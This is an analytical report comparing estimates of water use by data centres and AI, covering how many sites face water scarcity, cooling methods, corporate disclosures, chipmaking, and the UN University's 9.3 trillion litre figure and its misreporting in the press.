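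By this kind of test, 25% of data centres face scarcity in at least one month of the year. *One-Quarter of Data Centers Are Located in Water-Stressed Areas, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) gives the exact number as 2,315. About 15% face scarcity for five months or more, and 6%, or 523 data centres, for nine months or more. A town can often get through one dry month on stored water, but Rosa and Sangiorgio write that people usually have to draw down groundwater and rivers when a gap lasts five months or longer.

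The United States has 39% of the data centres on the map. Slightly more than a fifth of the US centres face at least one month of scarcity, which is a little below the world average. In all other countries combined, the share is about 27%. In the US, 14% face five months or more.

Many people and industries are in the same position as this quarter of data centres. Rosa estimates that about four billion people, roughly half the world's population, experience at least a month of water scarcity a year. Rosa and Sangiorgio report that, in earlier research, 43% of the world's coal-fired power capacity was in such places. These studies use different methods, so the shares are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that data centres are unusually concentrated in dry regions.

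The share could rise to one in three "as soon as the 2040s". Nield explains that this projection assumes 3 °C of warming, so the date depends on how quickly the world gets there, which could take as little as ten years. The five climate models in the 2025 study reached 3 °C between 2039 and 2068, in a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. If the new study uses the same dates, the 2040s are near the early end of the range. In the 2025 study, Rosa and Sangiorgio write that 3 °C is the warming expected by the end of the century under current policies.

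Most of the data centres that would newly face scarcity are in the United States, while the number facing it in Britain and Germany would hardly change. This may be because gaps worsen in several eastern and midwestern states that had little trouble before, as the 2025 map shows. These states include Illinois and Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world.

### Who shares the water

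Rosa and Sangiorgio also found that cities are the main water users in the basins of 41% of data centres, and farms in those of another 28%. Farming consumes about 90% of the water people use worldwide, so data centres are not spread out in the same way as water use. Companies tend to build them near cities, where they find customers, power lines and fibre-optic cables.

These percentages are shares of data centre sites, not of the water they use. They cover all 9,347 data centres, including the three quarters that face no scarcity. Sharing a basin does not by itself cause competition where there is enough water for everyone, although Nield describes the 41% as "competing directly" with cities for water.

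The researchers point out that data centre companies usually have the money to secure a water supply, so the main risk from a shortage may fall on their neighbours. They leave open whether the scarcity on their map measurably affects either the companies or their neighbours.

### What a count of sites leaves out

The 25% is a share of buildings, so a small server building counts the same as a campus that uses as much water as a town. The share of data centres' water use in dry months and places could be much higher or lower.

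It also depends on how each building is cooled. Southern Nevada is one of the driest parts of the United States, and its building codes ban evaporative cooling in all new developments, according to *Beneath the surface*, a study by the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings (Laudisio, Cotran and colleagues). A new data centre there would count as exposed to scarcity but use very little water for cooling.

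For most sites, nobody outside the company knows which cooling system they use. When the Californian research group Next 10 mapped the state's data centres, it found no public information on cooling for the vast majority. Laudisio and colleagues expect new data centres for AI to rely mainly on dry cooling, with some water on hot days, but Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) describes evaporative cooling as especially common in newer, larger facilities.

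The map also does not show where the water comes from. Water Foundation estimates that municipal systems supply 97% of the water that American data centres use, and a city may pipe its water from a reservoir or river in another cell. The power plants that supply data centres are also often elsewhere. A data centre in a rainy county can buy electricity from a coal plant that evaporates water in a dry county and still be counted as unexposed.

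Finally, a data centre can lie inside a gap without having caused it. In most of these places, farms and cities were already consuming too much water before the data centre opened, and would continue to do so if it closed. The water a data centre evaporates during a month of scarcity still adds to the gap, litre for litre, but working out how much it adds requires an estimate of each site's water use. Marston and colleagues have tried to estimate this for the United States. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, they matched each data centre with its most likely sources of electricity and water, estimated its direct and indirect water consumption, and adjusted the volumes for the pressure on local supplies.

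### Why other counts differ

Other published shares range from a quarter to more than two thirds, and each count uses its own test of water stress. Laudisio and colleagues find that 43% of data centres are in areas of high water stress. The investment research company MSCI puts the share at one in four by 2050 in *When AI Meets Water Scarcity* (2025). A Bloomberg analysis, cited in TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Boom is Draining Water From Drought-Prone Areas* (2025), found that more than two thirds of the data centres built since 2022 are in water-stressed regions. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) reports almost the same share for planned projects.

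| Source | Data centres counted | Share | What a site needs to be included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Sangiorgio | 9,347 worldwide | 25% | At least one month a year in which consumption exceeds renewable water, after environmental flow |
| Laudisio and colleagues | 9,055 worldwide | 43% | A ten-year average of 40 or more on a stress index from 1 to 100 |
| MSCI | 13,558 worldwide | about 25% | More days of scarcity in 2050 than in 2024 |
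| Bloomberg, cited by TechRepublic | New US sites since 2022 | over two thirds | A water-stressed region |
| James | 809 planned US projects | two thirds | A drought area |

The S&P index compares total demand for water with the renewable supply. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, uses the same threshold of 40 in its Aqueduct atlas, where it means that demand has reached 40% of supply. A place can pass that threshold when demand is less than half of supply, whereas Rosa and Sangiorgio include a site only when people consume more water than is available. This probably explains most of the difference between 43% and 25%. The ten-year average has the opposite effect, since it can hide a short dry season.

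The two studies' projections also differ. Laudisio and colleagues expect the share to rise only from 43% to 45% by the 2050s. Their scenario reaches about 2.1 °C of warming by mid-century, well short of 3 °C. A ten-year average also responds less to a longer dry season than a test that a single month can trigger.

MSCI's "one in four" matches Rosa and Sangiorgio's figure by coincidence. It counts data centres where scarcity will get worse, whatever the level today. A site that goes from no days of scarcity a year to ten is included, but one that already has scarcity all year is not, because it can't gain any more days. Brazil is among the countries where MSCI expects the most trouble, while Laudisio and colleagues find only 8% of Brazilian data centres under high stress now. These findings can both be right, because one is about future change and the other is about current stress. MSCI also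 gives two conflicting definitions of scarcity. The notes to its maps define it as demand above 60% of supply, and the main text defines it as demand at least 60% greater than supply. The notes probably give the intended meaning, as the main text's definition would require an extreme shortage.

Drought means that a place is drier than normal for that place, so a rainy region can be in drought while a desert is not. A drought may also end before a planned data centre opens. The two thirds that James reports therefore reflects the weather at the time of the analysis more than the long-term water supply.

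Bloomberg's figure differs widely from Rosa and Sangiorgio's one fifth for the United States, but it covers only recent construction and probably uses a lower threshold. Water Foundation, which repeats the figure, describes the areas as under "high water stress", the Aqueduct atlas's name for the category that starts at 40%. TechRepublic overstates the finding when it describes them as places where people already struggle to get clean water, because a water stress index compares use with supply and does not measure whether households have safe tap water.

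If Bloomberg did use that threshold, the closest comparison is S&P's figure of 38% for all American data centres. New ones would then be much more likely than older ones to be in stressed areas. MSCI finds a smaller difference in the same direction worldwide. About 30% of the 680 data centres under construction that it examined are in places where scarcity is set to worsen, compared with about 25% of those already running.

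## Worldwide estimates for data centres and for AI alone

Estimates of how much water data centres use worldwide range from 222 billion to 23.7 trillion litres a year, mainly because researchers have counted different things. The smallest covers only the water that evaporates at the data centres. The largest also covers power plants and chip factories, and includes the water they return to rivers.

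### Cooling water on site

In August 2026 the Norwegian research company Rystad Energy estimated that data centres had consumed 222 billion litres of water for cooling in 2025. In *Tech Thirst*, Le and Selvaraju expect this to reach 644 billion litres by 2030 if operators take no further steps to save water. Moderate savings would bring the 2030 figure down to 543 billion, and aggressive savings to 388 billion. They describe the 644 billion figure as a central case in one place and the worst case in another, so it is unclear whether they consider it the most likely outcome.

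Rystad's forecast for water use rises more steeply than forecasts of electricity use. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that data centres will use 950 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 billion in 2025. Dividing Rystad's water figures by the IEA's electricity figures gives 0.46 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and 0.68 in 2030. The 2030 figure is 0.57 with moderate savings and 0.41 in the aggressive case, so data centres use less water per kilowatt-hour than in 2025 only in the aggressive case.

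Rystad may expect electricity use to grow faster than the IEA does. Water use per kilowatt-hour could also rise because computing is moving into larger data centres. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), refrigerant circulating through indoor coils provides about four fifths of the cooling in enterprise data centres, which organisations run for their own use. This takes far less water than the evaporative systems in about half of hyperscale data centres, the huge ones that companies such as Google and Microsoft run.

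Global Water Intelligence (GWI), a British market research company for the water industry, expects the opposite trend. It forecast that on-site consumption would grow by just over 50% by 2030 while data centre capacity doubled, as Dubey reported in *New Data from Global Water Intelligence Reveals Impact of Hyperscale Data Center* (2025). Applied to Rystad's 222 billion litres, that growth would give about 340 billion litres in 2030, less than Rystad's most optimistic case.

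Forecasts can differ this much because water use depends heavily on the choice of cooling equipment. *Watering the New Economy* (2026), a report by GWI and the water technology company Xylem, gives typical figures. A cooling tower consumes about 1.85 litres of water per kilowatt-hour the computers use, and it usually runs all year. A system that draws outside air through a wet pad consumes about 0.63 litres per kilowatt-hour while it is on, but it usually runs for only 5 to 20% of the year, so its annual average is often below 0.1. An operator who can use a wet pad instead of a tower may therefore cut on-site water consumption by more than 90%.

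Wet pads do not work well in humid air, and the IEA expects Asia and the Pacific, where much of the climate is warm and humid, to account for about half of data centres' water consumption by 2030. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports using 0.02 litres of water per kilowatt-hour in Stockholm and 2.85 in Jakarta.

Power plants would consume some of the water that operators save on site, because dry cooling uses more electricity. Rystad's totals exclude that water. Le and Selvaraju estimate that dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres for every kilowatt-hour that the computers use, but needs another 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours to run. The saving disappears if power plants consume more than 2.9 litres per kilowatt-hour at the upper end of that range, or 7.2 at the lower end. The American average is 4.5, so dry cooling could raise or lower total water consumption in the United States. If dry cooling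 alone accounted for the difference between 644 and 388 billion litres, data centres would need 36 to 88 billion more kilowatt-hours a year, or 4 to 9% of the electricity that the IEA expects them to use in 2030.

Le and Selvaraju also expect regions with high or extremely high water stress to account for 34% of on-site consumption in 2030. They calculate that requiring the least water-intensive cooling in those regions would reduce consumption there by 45%.

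### Where the 1.2 billion cubic metres come from

In a short box in *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimates that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres of water in 2023, the base year of the calculation, and that this could rise to about 1,200 billion litres (1.2 billion cubic metres) in 2030. Discussions of cooling often quote the 2030 figure as a forecast.

Both figures include water used off site. In 2023, cooling the data centres accounted for a quarter of the total, or about 140 billion litres, and power supply and chipmaking accounted for the rest. The IEA doesn't state how much of the 2030 total is for cooling. But its model keeps the water use of each cooling technology at the 2023 level, so on-site consumption should grow roughly in line with electricity, to about 360 billion litres. That would be about 30% of the 2030 total of 1.2 billion cubic metres (1,200 billion litres).

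Arup, an engineering firm, quotes both totals in a commentary on outdoor cooling equipment, where a reader would naturally mistake them for cooling water. The IEA's own chart could mislead readers in a different way, because its title describes the water as "for AI" although the figures cover all data centres.

The IEA and Rystad are fairly close on how much water data centres use now. If the IEA's figure of 140 billion litres for 2023 grew as fast as electricity use, on-site consumption would have been about 180 billion litres in 2025, compared with Rystad's 222 billion. Their forecasts for 2030 are much further apart, unless operators save water aggressively.

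The IEA expects water use for power generation to grow more slowly than electricity use, because wind and solar plants need at most a hundredth of the water that fossil-fuel plants do. Its list of power sources does not include hydropower, so the total apparently excludes evaporation from reservoirs. Spencer and Singh's 2026 report for the IEA has no chapter on water. Its electricity forecast for 2030 is 950 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 945 billion in the previous year's forecast, so there is little reason to revise the figure of 1,200 billion litres.

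### An early forecast for AI

In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) drew attention to AI's part in data centres' water use when developers often published their models' carbon emissions but not their water use. They estimated that training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, in Microsoft's American data centres could consume 5.4 million litres of water, of which only 700,000 would evaporate on site.

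The best-known figure from Li, Ren and colleagues is a forecast that AI worldwide will account for the withdrawal of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027. Power plants return most of this water, and the researchers expected only 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9%, to evaporate. They started from a forecast that AI would use 85 to 134 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity that year. Both ends of their range work out at about 49 litres withdrawn per kilowatt-hour, close to the average of 44 for American power plants.

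Later writers have often dropped the distinction between withdrawal and consumption. The World Bank's *When the cloud meets a thirsty world* calls the 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres "water demand" and compares it with four to six times Denmark's annual withdrawals. That comparison is fair, since both figures are withdrawals. But a reader who compares the same figure with the IEA's 1.2 billion cubic metres, which measures consumption, would wrongly conclude that AI will need several times as much water as all data centres.

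The forecast is now largely outdated, because AI has grown faster than Li, Ren and colleagues assumed. More recent estimates suggest that AI may have used more electricity in 2025 than they expected for 2027.

### How much water AI used in 2025

*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates that AI's water use could have reached 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres in 2025, including the water that power plants consumed to supply its electricity. De Vries-Gao had to infer both AI's electricity use and the water used per kilowatt-hour because companies publish neither.

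The electricity figure is based on the supply of chips. In an earlier article in *Joule*, de Vries-Gao used the capacity of chip-packaging factories to estimate how many AI chips the industry could produce, and then estimated how much power the finished machines would draw. The low estimate was 9.4 gigawatts, and the high estimate, which AI might reach by the end of 2025, was 23 gigawatts. Over a full year, these would amount to 82 and 201 billion kilowatt-hours.

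For the water, de Vries-Gao used the average performance of data centres in general. Dividing the water estimate by the electricity gives the same rate at both ends of the range, about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour:

*82 billion kWh × 3.8 = 312 billion litres*

*201 billion kWh × 3.8 = 764 billion litres*

The range therefore reflects only the uncertainty about electricity and treats the water rate as known, although de Vries-Gao told The Independent that AI's water use is "even more difficult to assess" than its carbon emissions. The top of the range is probably too high for 2025, because it is calculated as if AI had drawn its year-end power all year. United Nations University researchers put AI at a fifth of data centres' electricity use in 2025, according to Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. That would be about 90 billion kilowatt-hours, close to the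 bottom of de Vries-Gao's range.

The rate of 3.8 litres is also much higher than the roughly 1.4 litres per kilowatt-hour implied by the IEA's total for 2023, excluding chipmaking. According to VU Amsterdam, de Vries-Gao examined sustainability reports from Apple, Google and Meta and concluded that indirect water use was probably three to four times the IEA's estimate. Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, which the IEA seems to exclude, may explain much of the difference. At the IEA's rate, AI would have consumed about 115 to 280 billion litres in 2025.

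De Vries-Gao's range and the IEA's 560 billion litres are based on different rates of water use per kilowatt-hour, so dividing the first by the second does not give AI's share. The result would be 56 to 137%, and the upper figure is impossible because AI cannot use more water than all data centres combined. At 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, all data centres would have consumed about 1,840 billion litres in 2025, and AI's share would be 17 to 42%.

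Even this assumes that AI uses as much water per kilowatt-hour as other computing. It may use less on site, because liquid-cooled AI racks can often work with dry coolers, or more, if companies put most of it in large buildings with evaporative cooling. If AI used a fifth of the cooling water, matching its share of the electricity, it would have consumed about 45 billion litres on site in 2025. The UN University researchers expect AI's share of the electricity to reach 40% by 2030. Their forecast of 9.3 trillion litres for all data centres that year is far higher than the IEA's.

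### What the companies disclose

Operators could replace many of these assumptions with measurements. But de Vries-Gao notes that their environmental reports do not separate AI from other computing, and often give too little information to work out how their data centres perform overall. Reporting is voluntary in most countries. The European Union requires data centres to report their water usage effectiveness (WUE), but only for the whole facility. Operators would also need an agreed method for dividing water use between AI and other computing, because one cooling tower may serve both racks that train AI models and racks that store email. De Vries-Gao wants governments to make companies disclose more.

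Xylem and Global Water Intelligence collected the water volumes that the largest companies reported for 2024. Amazon disclosed no total that year. For 2025 it reported 2.5 billion gallons (about 9.5 billion litres), according to a news item listed alongside Feedbagel's *UN Report Warns Data Centers Could Consume 9.3 Trillion Liters of Water*. This is probably a withdrawal figure, since AWS calculates its water usage effectiveness (WUE) from withdrawals.

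| Company | Consumed (billion litres) | Withdrawn (billion litres) | Latest WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 29.5 | 37.4 | No official company-wide figure |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 0.27 |
| Meta, 2024 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.19, from withdrawals |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not disclosed | About 9.5 | 0.12, from withdrawals |

These totals exclude the water used by power plants and chip factories. Le and Selvaraju warn against ranking the companies by WUE, because they operate in different climates, treat rented buildings differently, and do not all use the same definition. Meta and Amazon divide water withdrawals by electricity use, which gives a higher WUE than dividing water consumption would.

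Google consumes about five times as much water as Microsoft. It reports a WUE of 1.15 for the facilities that run its AI. Xylem and GWI calculated the same figure from the water and electricity use of all Google's data centres, which suggests that Google applied its general average to AI. If so, the figure is little help in judging whether AI needs more or less cooling water than Google's other services.

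Google, Microsoft and Meta together consumed about 38 billion litres of water in 2024, about a sixth of Rystad's on-site estimate for the following year. The rest is consumed by Amazon, Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which publishes no total, and many other operators. Some of these operators rent out space to many customers at once. Two of the biggest, Digital Realty and Equinix, report 0.59 and 0.91 litres per kilowatt-hour, several times the rates of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Applying the rates of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon to the whole industry would therefore produce too low an estimate.

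### Water for making chips

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers in ultrapure water, and making one litre of it can take four litres of ordinary water. The IEA estimates that making chips for data centres will consume about 70 billion litres of water in 2030, over 50% more than in 2023. That would be about 6% of the IEA's estimated total for data centres.

The IEA assumes that each square centimetre of wafer will need as much water in 2030 as in 2023. Xylem and Global Water Intelligence expect chipmaking to become 27% more water-intensive by 2030, because advanced chips have more layers and need more etching and washing. A 27% increase would raise the IEA's figure to about 90 billion litres, still a small part of the total.

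The water matters more locally, because advanced chip factories are concentrated in a few places. Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's advanced chips and relies on typhoons to replenish its groundwater, according to Chatham House's *AI water usage requires governments to rethink their approach to water* (2026). During a 2021 drought, the chipmaker TSMC had to spend $28.6 million trucking water to its Taiwanese factories.

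### The estimate of 23.7 trillion litres

*Watering the New Economy* contains by far the largest current estimate. Xylem and GWI calculate that data centres, chip factories and the power plants that supply them withdrew 23.7 cubic kilometres of water in 2025, or 23.7 trillion litres. They expect withdrawals to grow by 129%, to more than 54 cubic kilometres, by 2050.

The total is more than 40 times the IEA's 560 billion litres, mostly because it measures withdrawals. According to Xylem and GWI, a coal plant withdraws about 70 litres per kilowatt-hour and returns 97% of them. Power plants account for 95% of data centres' water withdrawals but only 54% of their water consumption.

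The estimate also covers far more than AI. It includes all data centres except those that mine bitcoin, as well as factories that make chips for phones, cars and other products. Xylem and GWI note that AI processors usually belong to the 5-nanometre generation of chips or later ones, which made up only 6.5% of the world chip market in 2025 by their breakdown. Xylem still announced the results as a forecast of water demand "across the AI value chain".

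Xylem and GWI's figure for water at power plants would have been much higher if they had used the ordinary grid mix. Instead, they count the renewable electricity that data centre companies buy under contract as electricity that the data centres use. This puts renewables at 67% of data centres' power in 2025, compared with 29% for everyone else on the grid. Such contracts help to pay for new wind and solar farms, but a data centre still draws on whatever plants are running at the time, including coal and gas plants at night.

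They also estimate that half an hour of intensive AI use, such as writing computer code, requires 616 millilitres of water: 458 at power plants, 28 for cooling the data centre and about 130 for making the chips. Only 9% of the total, about 55 millilitres, is consumed. They equate the half hour to 96 ordinary ChatGPT questions, so each question consumes a little over half a millilitre.

Both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. Xylem sells water technology, and GWI sells market research to the water industry. The report recommends that technology companies pay for repairing leaks and reusing wastewater, and one case study describes Amazon funding the installation of Xylem's leak-detection technology in Mexico. A forecast of fast-growing demand helps sell such projects. The numbers may still be right, and the report itself notes that 23.7 cubic kilometres is only 3.7% of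 industrial water withdrawals.

However, the forecast for 2050 contains an inconsistency. Xylem's press release attributes about 54% of the growth to power generation, 42% to chipmaking and 4% to data centres, but the report forecasts that withdrawals for power generation will rise by only 18%. Even if power plants had withdrawn all of the 23.7 cubic kilometres in 2025, an 18% rise would add 4.3 cubic kilometres, or about 14% of the expected growth of 31. Most of the increase must therefore come from chip factories, whose withdrawals are forecast to grow sevenfold. That increase depends on how many chips the world will make for all purposes in 2050.

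### The estimates compared

All volumes are in billions of litres a year. "Power" means the water used to supply data centres with electricity.

| Source | Year | Volume | Scope | Type of use | Computing covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Selvaraju | 2025 | 222 | On site | Consumption | All |
| Le and Selvaraju | 2030 | 388–644 | On site | Consumption | All |
| IEA | 2023 | 560 | On site, power, chips | Consumption | All |
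| IEA | 2030 | 1,200 | On site, power, chips | Consumption | All |
| De Vries-Gao | 2025 | 312.5–764.6 | On site, power | Consumption | AI only |
| Li, Ren and colleagues | 2027 | 380–600 | On site, power | Consumption | AI only |
| Li, Ren and colleagues | 2027 | 4,200–6,600 | On site, power | Withdrawal | AI only |
| Xylem and Global Water Intelligence | 2025 | 23,700 | On site, power, chip factories and their power | Withdrawal | All, plus chips for other products |
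| Xylem and Global Water Intelligence | 2050 | Over 54,000 | On site, power, chip factories and their power | Withdrawal | All, plus chips for other products |

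## The United Nations University figure of 9.3 trillion litres by 2030

The United Nations University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health estimates that generating electricity for the world's data centres will take 9.3 trillion litres of water in 2030. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues published the figure in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* on 3 June 2026. It is almost eight times the IEA's forecast of 1.2 trillion litres for the same year, even though the IEA also counts cooling and chipmaking. Both start from the same forecast of electricity use, but the results differ because they assign different amounts of water to each kilowatt-hour.

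### The water factor

Aczel and colleagues expect data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours (945 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2030. They multiply this by a world-average water factor for electricity, which a reader can recover by division:

*9.32 trillion litres ÷ 945 billion kWh = 9.86 litres per kWh*

Their smaller figures use the same factor. They estimate that training GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 60 million kilowatt-hours and 592 million litres, and that generating one image takes 2.9 watt-hours and 28.6 millilitres. Both estimates come to just under 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour.

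This is about twice the highest consumption factor that Masanet gives for thermal power plants, which is just under 5 litres. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* gives an American average of 3.1 litres, and 3.7 litres for the electricity that Meta's data centres used worldwide in 2023, according to the company. For an average to be as high as the one used here, it must include sources that lose far more water than ordinary power plants do.

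Aczel and colleagues identify two such sources, bioenergy and hydropower. They put the water footprint of bioenergy at more than 30 times that of coal, presumably because some fuel crops need irrigation. But bioenergy supplies only 2 to 3% of the world's electricity, while hydropower supplies about 14%, so hydropower probably affects the average more.

### How reservoirs raise the factor

Water that passes through a hydroelectric dam's turbines returns to the river. The dam consumes water through evaporation from its reservoir, and analysts disagree about how much of that evaporation to attribute to electricity generation.

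Suppose a reservoir loses 100 billion litres of water a year to evaporation and its dam generates 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Attributing all of this loss, called gross evaporation, to electricity gives 100 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the valley's river, soil and plants already lost 60 billion litres a year before the dam flooded it, the dam added only 40 billion. Counting only this added loss, called net evaporation, gives 40 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the reservoir also supplies irrigation, controls floods and is used for boating, an analyst can divide the 40 billion litres equally among the four uses, which leaves 10 litres per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

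These choices matter just as much for real dams. Masanet cites an American study that gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour when all gross evaporation is attributed to electricity, but 4.32 when net evaporation is divided equally among the reservoirs' uses. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) uses 8.0 and acknowledges that the method is contested. *Beyond Performance* (2025), a study of the environmental impact of databases, uses a median of about 51.

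Withdrawal factors vary even more. A method the World Resources Institute published in 2020 counts all the water that passes through hydropower turbines as withdrawn, even when it flows downstream for others to use. Masanet reports that this can make a region's withdrawal factor for hydropower more than 1,000 times its consumption factor.

Hydropower can account for most of the world average water consumption per kilowatt-hour even though it supplies only a seventh of the electricity. The example below assumes that all other sources consume an average of 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, and applies the resulting world average to the 945 billion kilowatt-hours forecast for 2030.

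| Hydropower factor (litres per kWh) | World average (litres per kWh) | Water for data centres in 2030 (trillion litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32 (net evaporation, shared among uses) | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 8.0 (Guidi and Dominici) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 51 (*Beyond Performance*) | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| 84 (gross evaporation, all charged to electricity) | 13.5 | 12.7 |

The American factors may not suit dams in other countries, but the accounting rule alone can change the total almost sixfold.

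### Which rule produced 9.3 trillion litres

Aczel and colleagues do not state how they treated reservoirs. They take their water factors from six earlier publications from 2015 to 2023, all co-written by Kaveh Madani, who also co-wrote the report. Masanet gave the report the lowest mark for openness about hydropower. This lack of openness is common in the field, where 85% of the studies that estimate water use at power plants neither mention hydropower's contribution nor explain how they count it.

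To produce a world average of 9.86 litres in the illustration above, hydropower would need a factor of about 58 litres per kilowatt-hour. If bioenergy consumes 60 litres per kilowatt-hour, 30 times an assumed 2 litres for coal, hydropower would still need about 48. Either factor is high enough to suggest that the underlying studies attributed most of the gross evaporation to electricity, but does not prove it, because evaporation per kilowatt-hour also depends on the climate and on how large the reservoir is for the power it produces.

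The national figures also point to hydropower. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of American electricity at 3.4 to 5.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is 43 to 66% below the world average and fairly close to other estimates. Their factors are much higher for countries with a lot of hydropower, at about 21 litres in Sweden and 29 in Brazil, with Canada and Switzerland in between. *Wattnet* (2026), a study of European grids, gives Switzerland an average of only 9.3 litres and a peak of 20. The difference may be partly because the *Wattnet* average includes imported electricity, which can come from countries that use less water to generate it.

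### A world average for data centres

Data centres draw a disproportionate share of their electricity from some countries' power plants. Aczel and colleagues count nearly half of all data centres in the United States, where their factor is at most 5.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. If half of the 945 billion kilowatt-hours came from the American grid and the rest had the world-average factor, the total would be at most 7.3 trillion litres. This correction is rough because a country's share of data centres can differ from its share of the electricity they use.

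Guidi and Dominici reached a much lower estimate by matching 472 American hyperscale data centres with the power plants in their regions. They estimated that generating 116 billion kilowatt-hours for these centres consumes about 226 billion litres of water a year, or roughly 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, including evaporation from reservoirs.

Aczel and colleagues also use almost the same factor for 2025 and 2030, although a growing share of wind and solar power would lower it. Masanet criticises the wider field for applying old factors to future years, and gives their report the lowest mark for its treatment of uncertainty. The report gives no range for its figure of 9.3 trillion litres, although the choice of hydropower factor could raise or lower it by trillions of litres.

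### AI's part, and what the total leaves out

The total covers all data centres, including those that store files, stream films and run company websites. Aczel and colleagues give separate water figures for AI, and for 2030 they assume that AI's share of data centre electricity doubles to 40%.

| | Electricity (billion kWh) | Water (trillion litres) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 448 | 4.5 |
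| AI, 2025 | 93 | 0.9 |
| All data centres, 2030 | 945 | 9.3 |
| AI, 2030 | 378 | 3.7 |

The figures cover the water used to generate electricity but exclude water evaporated from the data centres' cooling towers. A reader could miss this, because Aczel and colleagues discuss on-site cooling at length, with examples of local disputes, and write that each kilowatt-hour has a water footprint "from electricity production and cooling". Adding Rystad's forecasts for on-site cooling in 2030, 388 to 644 billion litres, would raise the 9.3 trillion litre total by only 4 to 7%.

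Aczel and colleagues mostly call the quantity a "water footprint". Masanet searched the report for terms describing its water estimates and found 45 loose ones, such as "footprint" and "needs", but no use of "withdrawal" or "consumption". The figure almost certainly measures consumption, because American power plants alone withdraw an average of about 44 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than four times the report's global factor.

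### How news reports changed the figure

Many accounts attributed the whole 9.3 trillion litres to AI. Global Issues' *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate* (2026), which reprints a story by the UN's own news service, says that "AI-related water consumption" could equal the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people. That comparison is for the water used by all data centres. Water Online's *Rising Emissions, Depleting Water And Vanishing Land* makes the same mistake in its summary. Aczel and colleagues' figure for AI is 3.7 trillion litres, which would equal the basic domestic needs of just over 500 million people.

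The wording of the institute's press release made the mistake easy to make. The version on the website of the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC, *UN Scientists*, 2026) says the forecast concerns "the global data centres powering artificial intelligence", which journalists could reasonably take to mean data centres built for AI.

Two science websites republished an article by Amanda Turnbull-McRae under different headlines. Live Science's headline, *AI could consume up 3% of world's electricity the UN warns* (2026), gives AI the share that Aczel and colleagues forecast for all data centres. AI's share would be about 1.2%. ScienceAlert's headline, *AI Could Soon Use More Water Than Humanity Drinks, UN Report Warns* (2026), refers to drinking water, whereas the report's comparison was with household needs. If each person drinks about 2 litres a day, the world's population will drink roughly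 6 trillion litres in 2030. On the report's figures, all data centres together would use more than that, but AI alone would not.

Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* attributes the total to AI in its headline and to data centres in its summary. It also states that a single text prompt can consume about 29 millilitres of water, but that is Aczel and colleagues' figure for generating an image. They assume a text prompt uses 0.42 watt-hours, which comes to about 4 millilitres at their water factor.

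### The needs of 1.3 billion people

Aczel and colleagues compare the 9.3 trillion litres with the minimum domestic needs of everyone in sub-Saharan Africa for a year. The arithmetic is correct:

*9.32 trillion litres ÷ 1.3 billion people ÷ 365 days = 19.6 litres per person per day*

Elsewhere, the United Nations University report uses 20 litres a day as a person's basic need. An average American home uses about 522 litres a day indoors, so 9.3 trillion litres would supply about 49 million American homes, or roughly 120 million people, for a year. The comparison based on 20 litres a day makes the same volume sound about ten times larger because it assumes a much lower standard of living.

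The comparison also mixes water consumption with water supply. Reservoir evaporation is consumption, but people consume only part of the 20 litres they are supplied. Masanet warns against comparisons of this kind. The mismatch makes the data centres' share look smaller, since comparing consumption alone would require even more households.

A more serious problem is that the comparison suggests a choice between data centres and households. Water that evaporates from a reservoir in Brazil would not otherwise reach a home in Nigeria. Sub-Saharan Africa withdraws only about 6% of its available water, and many people there lack water because they have no pumps, pipes or treatment works. The 9.3 trillion litres is also less than 2% of the roughly 535 trillion litres that the world's towns and cities withdrew in 2023.

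### The argument for a full footprint

Aczel and colleagues count water and land because measuring carbon alone can hide harm. By their figures, replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by an average of 72% but uses a hundred times as much land and far more water. Brazil's electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the world average, but its water and land footprints are almost three times the average. A company that looked only at carbon could move its computing to such a grid and call the result sustainable. They also say that people near dams, power plants and data centres bear many of the costs, while the benefits of AI spread across borders. They want governments to require companies to report all three footprints in a standard form.

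*Making AI Less "Thirsty"* argues that companies should account for the water used to generate the electricity they buy, just as they already report the carbon emissions. Masanet accepts this principle and includes power plants in the formula for data centres' water use, but criticises how Aczel and colleagues carried out the calculation. Masanet gave their report the lowest mark on 18 of 22 criteria and the top mark on none. The criteria include whether researchers justify their assumptions, discuss the limits of their methods and obtain an independent review.

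Guidi and Dominici raise a different objection to large totals, arguing that even a national one cannot show who should act where. Cooling water comes from a particular basin, where a local utility or water authority can act. The water used for electricity depends on which power plants serve the region, and grid operators have more control over that. Guidi and Dominici therefore map the two uses separately. The problem is greater for a global total.

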